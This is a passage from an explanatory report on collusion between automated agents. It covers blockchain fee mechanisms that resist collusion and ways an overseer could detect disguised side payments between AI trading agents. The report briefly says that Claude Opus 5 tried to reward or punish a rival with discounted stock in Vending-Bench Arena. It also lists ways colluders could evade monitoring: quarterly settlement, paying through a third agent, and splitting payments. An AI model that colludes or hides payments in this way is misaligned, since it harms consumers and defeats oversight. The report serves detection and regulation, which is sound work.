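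- Each user does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid.
- The producer and any one user cannot raise their combined payoff by departing from the rules.

The only rule that satisfies both never confirms a transaction. This remains true if the rule can burn money or choose transactions at random.

For rules without randomness, the proof first shows that the producer can earn nothing from fees. Under a truthful rule, a confirmed user pays the lowest bid that would have been enough, say 10, so raising its bid from 11 to 12 doesn't affect that user. If the raise changed the producer's revenue, the two could profit by agreeing on which bid to submit, so the revenue must stay the same.

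Revenue can't jump at 10 either. If it rose by 1 there, a user with a value of 9.99 could bid 10, lose 0.01 and share the producer's gain of 1. A similar deal rules out a fall. Revenue therefore does not depend on any single user's bid, so lowering every bid to zero, one at a time, leaves it unchanged. Since there is no money to collect when all bids are zero, revenue must be zero whatever users bid.

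The limit on block space completes the proof. Suppose the rule confirms a user that bids 10 alongside certain other bids. Now add new users that each value confirmation at 11, enough of them that the block can't hold them all and at least one misses out. The producer can ask that user to bid 10, put it in the original user's place and ignore the other newcomers. The rule then confirms that user at a price of at most 10, so the user gains at least 1. The producer loses nothing, because it earns no fees either way. The two therefore have a profitable deal of the kind the rule was supposed to prevent.

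The first half of the proof shows that, even with unlimited space, a rule that meets both requirements leaves the producer without fee income. Ethereum's producers still have a reason to take part, because they receive a fixed reward for each block.

### What happens when the requirements are relaxed

A weaker test for collusion does not help much. Chung and colleagues require only that the producer and all the users together cannot gain at the network's expense. They find that, when block space is limited, no truthful rule can pass this test and also give the producer no reason to break the rules alone. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, study blocks with room for one transaction. They leave open whether a randomised rule could meet all the requirements, but prove that any such rule would achieve at most 84.2% of the best possible joint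 payoff in the worst case.

Limiting the size of the group does not help much either. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) proves that a rule that resists deals between the producer and two users also resists larger deals, if it breaks ties consistently. So if such a rule is open to collusion, a group of three or fewer can exploit it. Small groups are easier to organise in the 12 seconds between blocks.

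Chung and Shi get around their own result by counting the cost of false bids. A bid that fails in one block may succeed in a later one, so a user who exaggerates risks having to pay. Their "burning second-price auction" relies on this risk and chooses the winners at random from the highest bids. If bidders expected to bear half the worst possible cost of a false bid, and the auction had to resist collusion between the producer and two users, it would confirm only 25 of the 100 highest bids.

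A committee can use cryptography to run the fee auction jointly, so that no single block producer controls it. But *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) notes that producers still earn no fees if the auction's rules must also prevent profitable side deals.

Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, therefore allow a deal to benefit its members as long as no honest user or producer outside it loses. With one producer, a rule can have any three of these four properties, but not all four: fee income for the producer, truthful bidding, honest behaviour by the producer, and this protection against deals between the producer and a user. A committee of at least three producers can achieve all four with a randomised auction if more than half of its members are honest. This standard is closer to preventing collusion as defined here, because a deal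 counts as collusion only if it harms an outsider. It does not protect holders of the currency, who lose when a deal reduces the amount burned.

### Partners who do not trust each other

These tests for collusion mostly assume that the partners know each other's values. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a user can also deceive the producer. Suppose the producer keeps the base fee of 10 and refunds 6 to users with a value of 5. A user with a value of 20 can claim a value of 5 and gain 16 instead of 10, which leaves the producer with 4 instead of 10.

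The producer could avoid this by giving everyone the same refund of 5. But if users' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, half of users would pay the full price of 10, and three-quarters would pay the refunded price of 5. The refund would cut the producer's average income per potential user from 5 to 3.75, so the producer would not offer it. A posted price can therefore hold among strangers even if the producer keeps the money.

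Burning the fee creates a different weakness. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) describes a producer that threatens to exclude anyone who does not pay it a private entry fee. With the same users and a burned base fee of 10, the most profitable entry fee is 5.

| Average per potential user | No entry fee | Entry fee of 5 |
|---|---|---|
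| Chance of taking part | 50% | 25% |
| User's gain | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Producer's income | 0 | 1.25 |
| Amount burned | 5.00 | 2.50 |

The joint payoff of the producer and users falls from 2.50 to 1.88, so a test for joint gains would miss this threat. If the producer received the base fee, it would have no reason to demand more, because a price of 10 already earns it the most.

Ganesh and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited block space, no useful fee rule can resist both entry fees and deals between trusting partners while keeping honest behaviour best for users and producers. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) drops the requirement to resist deals. Without encryption or randomness, the only rules that meet the remaining requirements are posted prices with a specially chosen burn, and these cannot handle limited block space.

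The analysis covers one block at a time. A user who can wait 12 seconds for another producer has less reason to give in to a threat.

### Paying for a place in the queue

Users also pay for their position within a block. Suppose an automated exchange holds $1,000 and 1,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Ignoring trading fees, a user who spends $100 gets 90.9 tokens. If a trader spends $100 just before the user does, the user gets only 75.8 tokens, and the trader can then sell its own 90.9 tokens for $118. The trader could therefore pay the producer up to $18 for arranging the transactions in this order.

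Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions. It is now the basis of an organised market in which specialised builders assemble whole blocks and bid for the producer to use theirs. Ganesh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this arrangement, called proposer-builder separation, had become dominant in practice. Builders now compete for what traders might otherwise have arranged privately, but the user in the example still gets 15 fewer tokens.

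EIP-1559 similarly lets the block producer keep tips in full. Roughgarden argues that burning any part of them would lead users and producers to arrange tips privately instead.

Fee rules are harder to design when a block's producer has its own stake in what the block contains. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World*, Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024) find that no useful rule in this setting can make honest behaviour best for both the users and the producer.

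### Smart contracts as enforcement

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Suppose a user wants to pay a producer 5 to include a transaction in the next block. The user deposits 5 in a contract that pays the producer if the transaction appears in that block and otherwise returns the money. This prevents the producer from taking the payment without including the transaction, and the user from refusing to pay afterwards.

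A smart contract can verify only what the blockchain records. It can't verify whether a user has lied about its own valuation, or what a vending machine charges for a drink unless someone reports the price. Agents that bid or trade on a blockchain could therefore enforce a collusive deal more easily than agents that sell physical goods.

Users who want to collude with each other first have to find each other. Chung and Shi explain that researchers concentrate on deals with block producers because large producers are well known, while users come and go. Trading agents that stay online for months may be easier to find, which would make rings of users a more realistic threat.

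Producers could also collude to lower the base fee, which would leave users more to spend on tips. Six empty blocks in a row would cut it by 55%. But each producer would have to give up the tips in its own block, and any of them could defect by filling its block and collecting the tips. Roughgarden therefore considers such a cartel fragile. A contract that compensated members for lost tips might make it more stable.

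### Could other markets use the same rules?

A platform that sells advertising could copy the posted price. Kolumbus and colleagues showed that bidding agents in an auction can cut the seller's revenue to zero by paying rivals to bid nothing. If earlier demand sets the price, such payments cannot lower it in the current sale, although bidders could still buy less to reduce later prices. The platform would also lose money if it set the price too low or set it so high that slots went unsold. When the price is too low, there are more buyers than slots, which gives buyers a reason to pay privately for a place.

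Few sellers would agree to burn their revenue. Roughgarden describes a less wasteful alternative that shares each block's base fee among the producers of later blocks, perhaps the next 1,000. A producer that refunded the fee to its own users would have to use its own money, because the fee goes to other producers. The scheme resists private deals as well as burning does, but it needs many independent producers, and a platform with a single owner has nobody else to pass the money to.

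## Finding disguised payments among ordinary transfers

On a blockchain, the right fee rule can leave some participants with nothing to gain from paying outside the system. Most marketplaces can't copy that rule, so they would have to look for side payments instead. An overseer, such as a marketplace operator or a regulator, might have records of the money, computing time, data and credits that move between agents. But nearly all of these transfers will be ordinary purchases, and a side payment may look just like one.

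### Prices against an outside market

Tax authorities have long dealt with disguised transfers. A multinational company can move profit to a low-tax country by having its subsidiary there overcharge its other subsidiaries. Most countries therefore apply the arm's-length principle, which taxes the group as if its members had charged each other what independent companies would charge. Independent companies' prices usually vary, so tax authorities accept a range. American rules often use the middle half of prices from comparable sales.

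An overseer could check sales of computing time in the same way. Suppose agent A sells agent B 1,000 hours of processor time at 20 cents an hour. In the same week, the median price between unrelated agents is $1 an hour, and the middle half of their sales are priced between 90 cents and $1.10. Compared with the median price, A has given B about $800.

A low price may be legitimate. A provider with idle machines might sell to anyone at 20 cents, so the overseer should check whether A offered its other customers the same price. Some goods have no market price to compare against. A tax inspector struggles to value a patent that only one company owns, and an overseer would have the same trouble valuing a data set or a forecast made for a single buyer.

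A purchase at the market price can be a side payment too, because the seller keeps the profit margin. The price check would miss it, but the overseer can ask whether the buyer needed the goods. Leslie (2018) argues in *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* that buying from a rival is more suspicious when the buyer has stock or spare capacity of its own. An example would be an agent that rents a rival's machines while its own stand idle.

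The seller's reasons matter as well. Leslie describes a synthetic rubber case in which DSM sold product to its competitor Exxon below the market price, although it might have earned more by selling directly to Exxon's customers. But the American judge Richard Posner saw nothing suspicious in a firm that is briefly short of stock buying from a competitor to avoid losing a customer.

Tax authorities also have the advantage of usually knowing which companies belong to the same group, whereas someone looking for a cartel has to search among all the rivals in a market.

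### One-way flows and closed loops

In ordinary trade, each side gives up something of similar value. An overseer can convert everything that two agents send each other into dollars and look for a lasting imbalance. Suppose that in one month A sends B $500 in money and $300 of computing time, and B sends A a data set. If the data set is worth $200, B has gained $600. But if it could be worth anywhere from $100 to $900, B may have gained as much as $700 or lost as much as $100, and the overseer can't tell which agent came out ahead.

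Stock and cryptocurrency exchanges look for money that returns to its starting point. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) defines *wash trading* as trading that creates the appearance of activity without a matching transfer of risk. For example, a trader might sell a token back and forth between two of its own accounts to make the token look popular.

Ling and colleagues considered which of the usual signs of wash trading would still work for x402 payments, and rejected most of them. Automated, frequent payments in identical amounts are suspicious on an exchange, but an honest AI agent pays for a metered service the same way. A shared source of funds is also weak evidence, because many customers may use the same wallet company.

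The sign that remains useful is whether value ever reaches someone outside the payer's control. In one cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the wallets' original funder.

This check can expose a seller that inflates its own sales, but it would miss most side payments because they go to a different owner. A payment to a rival with no visible link to the payer would probably be among the 15% of x402 payments that Ling and colleagues could not assign to any cluster.

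Ling and colleagues' work on ownership is more useful here, since an overseer has to know which wallets belong to rivals. The 112 busiest paying wallets made just over half of all payments. When they grouped the wallets by operator, they found that three operators accounted for that share.

They also measured how well the daily timing of payments distinguishes kinds of payers. Wallets that paid advertised services usually had a strong daily rhythm, while wallets in provably circular schemes paid at a nearly constant rate. In 85% of random pairs with one wallet from each group, the wallet that paid an advertised service had the stronger rhythm. A nearly constant rate is therefore a useful clue to a circular scheme but not proof, because an honest agent may also work around the clock.

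### Payments that follow the bidding

If one agent pays another to compete less, the payments should come after the recipient has competed less. In an invented example, agents A and B bid for advertising slots in ten first-price auctions. After some of the auctions, A sends B credits for an online service and records the transfer as payment for market reports.

| Auction | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Credits from A to B the next day |
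|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | A | 15 |
| 2 | 39 | 42 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | A | 14 |
| 4 | 41 | 37 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | A | 16 |
| 6 | 38 | 40 | B | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 5 | A | 13 |
| 8 | 43 | 40 | A | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | A | 15 |
| 10 | 37 | 41 | B | 0 |

A sent credits after five of the ten auctions, exactly the five in which B bid 5 or less. There are 252 ways to choose five auctions out of ten, so if A's payments had nothing to do with B's bids, a perfect match would occur only 0.4% of the time.

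A's owner might explain that A buys reports only for slots it has won. To test this, the overseer can look at only the seven auctions that A won. A paid after the five in which B bid low, but not after auctions 4 and 8, in which B bid normally. There are 21 ways to choose five auctions out of seven, so the chance that the payments would match the low bids by coincidence is now 4.8%. This is much weaker evidence, and the overseer would need more auctions to rule out the owner's explanation.

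A seems to be sharing its savings with B. Each of A's payments equals half the difference between 40 and A's winning bid, and 40 is close to the average winning bid of 41.4 in the five auctions where B bid normally.

Quotas allow a similar check. Leslie notes that Harrington regards it as a "collusive marker" when purchases between rivals restore their historical market shares. A collusive marker is behaviour that fits collusion much better than competition.

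Colluders can obscure these patterns by paying less often. The New York stamp dealers settled their accounts every quarter. If A and B did the same, the overseer would see one payment of 73 credits and would need many quarters of data to link the payments to B's bids. A could also pay through a third agent. If two sellers promise to compensate each other for undercutting and neither undercuts, there is no payment to find.

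Checking many pairs of agents also turns up coincidences. Among 10,000 innocent pairs, each with five payments and five low bids across ten auctions, about 40 would have their payments and low bids in exactly the same auctions by chance.

### Access that follows a rival's prices

An agent can reward or punish a rival without sending it money. Claude Opus 5 tried to do this with discounted stock in Vending-Bench Arena. An agent could also restrict a rival's access to a model whenever the rival cut its prices.

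To detect this, the overseer needs B's price history and a log of every change in B's access, including slower service and lower usage limits. Suppose B cut its prices in five of the 20 weeks on record, and A restricted B's access in the week after four of those cuts but after only one of the other 15 weeks. If the restrictions were unrelated to B's prices, a match at least this close would occur about 0.5% of the time.

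A may have had an innocent reason to restrict B's access when B ran promotions. A holiday season, for example, might lead B to run promotions and also leave A short of capacity. A would then have restricted its other customers too, so the overseer should check how A treated customers that do not compete with it. The overseer should also check the order of events, because if B raised its prices after losing access, it may have been passing on higher costs.

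This check fails when the threat works, because the log then records uninterrupted service.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when side payments are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are collusive, and a test catches 95% of the collusive transfers but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 950 collusive transfers and 9,990 honest ones.

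| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive transfers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest transfers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All transfers | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, flag collusive transfers. If each alarm costs $50 to investigate, the overseer spends $547,000, or $576 for each collusive transfer it finds. At the 26-cent average that Hodge found for x402 payments, those 950 transfers would be worth $247.

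The overseer can't ignore small payments. In a second-price auction between learning agents, payments of a cent can be enough to eliminate the seller's revenue. A minimum amount for review would also be easy to evade. Money launderers split large cash deposits into smaller ones to stay below reporting limits, and software can split payments at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that 136.7 million x402 payments incurred about $356,000 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

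Anti-money-laundering units already receive more reports than they can use. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities had investigated only about 10% of banks' suspicious-transaction reports further. The other 90% may have included illicit transactions, since nobody followed them up.

An overseer may do better to judge all the transfers between two agents together. Market manipulation usually takes several steps, and *Your Agent Says Yes* warns that individually acceptable actions can add up to harmful behaviour. Suppose the million transfers come from 20,000 pairs of agents with 50 transfers each, and 20 of those pairs are colluding. The overseer investigates a pair only if the test flags at least five of its transfers. If the test's errors are independent, the overseer will investigate all 20 colluding pairs and only about three honest ones.

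False alarms tend to repeat, because two agents with an honest reason for an unusual price, such as a long-term contract, will trigger the test every time they trade. If all the false alarms come from the same 1% of honest pairs, the overseer will investigate about 200 honest pairs along with the 20 colluding ones, so again only about 9% of its suspicions will be right.

A second test can help if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If the two tests were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, 90% of the transfers flagged by both would be collusive. The errors of the price check and the timing check might be close to unrelated, because a long-term discount explains a low price but not why payments follow a rival's low bids.

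In practice, nobody could be sure that a test catches 95% of side payments. Harrington warns that researchers can study only the cartels that authorities discovered and prosecuted, which may be the less effective ones. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning tests reliably separated collusive from competitive tenders, but those tests examined bids rather than payments.

### Identities, logs and privacy

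| Check | Records the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Price | What A sold, how much and at what price, and what unrelated agents paid that week |
| Direction | Everything the two owners sent each other, converted into one unit |
| Timing | Every bid, result and sales figure, and the time of each transfer |
| Access | Permissions, usage limits and service speeds, along with the rival's prices |

All these checks require the overseer to know who owns each agent. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, rename or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, which makes it hard to link the new version to the old one's record. An identity tied to the owner would be harder to discard. Marketplaces could require owners to sign for their agents, as AP2 requires for spending, although an owner might still use a shell company to conceal their identity.

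Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, expects automation to leave more evidence. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, he argued that every automated bid is a structured record and that every query to a language-model pricing assistant leaves a log. But according to an article described by PYMNTS, when agents bargain with each other, their exchanges may be private, unrecorded or unreadable to people.

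An investigator with legal powers can demand a company's internal records, if the company has kept them, but a marketplace may see only prices and sales. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes that marketplaces require companies to share the results of monitoring their own agents. If an agent's written reasoning revealed collusion, its company would have to inform the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If this monitoring failed, the marketplace would look for matching price rises across all sellers and suspend the agents involved.

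A full record of transfers would reveal each company's suppliers, costs and plans. Rivals who could read it might also use it to collude, since they could check each other's sales as the lysine producers did. The overseer should therefore keep the details from participants and publish only old or aggregated figures.

A US settlement imposes limits of this kind on RealPage, which makes rent-setting software for landlords. According to Glad, RealPage may use only rental data that is at least 12 months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state.

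Checks can also hold up honest trade. In the earlier example, an overseer that froze every flagged transfer until someone reviewed it would delay 9,990 honest payments. Agents that need data within seconds might stop buying it from rivals, even when a rival is the best supplier.

### What a payment proves in court

In the United States, competitors can legally charge the same high price if each decides to do so independently. Direct evidence of an agreement is rare, so plaintiffs usually combine parallel prices with "plus factors", which are other facts that point to an agreement. A payment between competitors can be one of them. Sellers may match each other's prices without an agreement by watching what the others charge, but this doesn't explain why one would pay another after each low bid.

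Leslie considers a payment with nothing in return inherently suspicious, which is why modern cartels tend to disguise payments as purchases. In *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011) call the strongest evidence of collusion "super plus factors". Leslie says these include sales between rivals at non-market prices with no other business purpose.

American courts disagree about whether purchases between competitors are evidence of collusion when they have a plausible business purpose. In a 2002 case about high-fructose corn syrup, Judge Posner treated purchases between competitors as evidence of a cartel. The industry had a lot of spare capacity at the time, and he reasoned that a firm that buys from a rival instead of expanding its own production protects the rival's market share.

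A different appeals court took a narrower view in *Valspar v. DuPont* (2017). Manufacturers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, had announced 31 parallel price increases in ten years and sold the pigment to each other, sometimes below the market price. The court ruled for the manufacturers without a trial. It reasoned that the sales were too small to change market shares much, that Hurricane Katrina had damaged one of DuPont's plants, and that some sales were part of a patent agreement. Leslie objects that the court never asked why a rival would supply DuPont instead of trying to win its customers.

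An overseer that suspects a disguised payment should record the circumstances of the purchase as well as the price. In Leslie's view, a purchase between rivals is stronger evidence of collusion if they had first shared their sales figures, or if their market shares stayed unusually stable.

A payment between AI agents might prove that the agents made a deal without proving that their owners knew about it. Glad argues that a person's intent lies in deciding to contribute to a system and rely on it, and depends on what that person knew. American courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. A 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal.

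European law does not require an explicit agreement. In a 2016 ruling cited by Mondaq, the European Court of Justice held that Lithuanian travel agents could be liable if they knew that a booking system capped the discounts they offered. By the same logic, an owner that learned of its agent's payments and let them continue might find it hard to deny responsibility.

### How authorities treated AI agents in 2026

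Authorities mostly applied existing law. An official of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority stressed that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, according to *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. The DRCF published a joint statement on AI agents in October 2026. France's competition authority devoted its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* to competition in the AI-agent sector.

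The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that Britain's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only if firms have an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. But the CMA can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding with each other. This power could matter for agents that keep prices high without paying each other. The CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion.

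In July 2026, the American court that had decided *Valspar* revived a lawsuit against competing hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave confidential data to a shared pricing platform, knew that their rivals did the same and usually followed the platform's recommendations. The court found these allegations enough for the case to proceed, but the plaintiffs still have to prove them. The court relied on the shared data, so plaintiffs may not need to find a payment to argue that firms had an agreement.

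Authorities also rely on insiders. In January 2026, the US Justice Department announced its first whistleblower reward in an antitrust case, $1 million for information about rigged online auctions of used vehicles. The CMA offers up to £250,000. Glad expects such rewards to work well against algorithmic collusion, because engineers, data scientists and sales staff may all know how a pricing system works.

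A tip can also greatly reduce the share of alarms that are false. If it narrows the search to a group of agents in which one transfer in ten is collusive, 91% of the same test's alarms would be right, instead of 9%.
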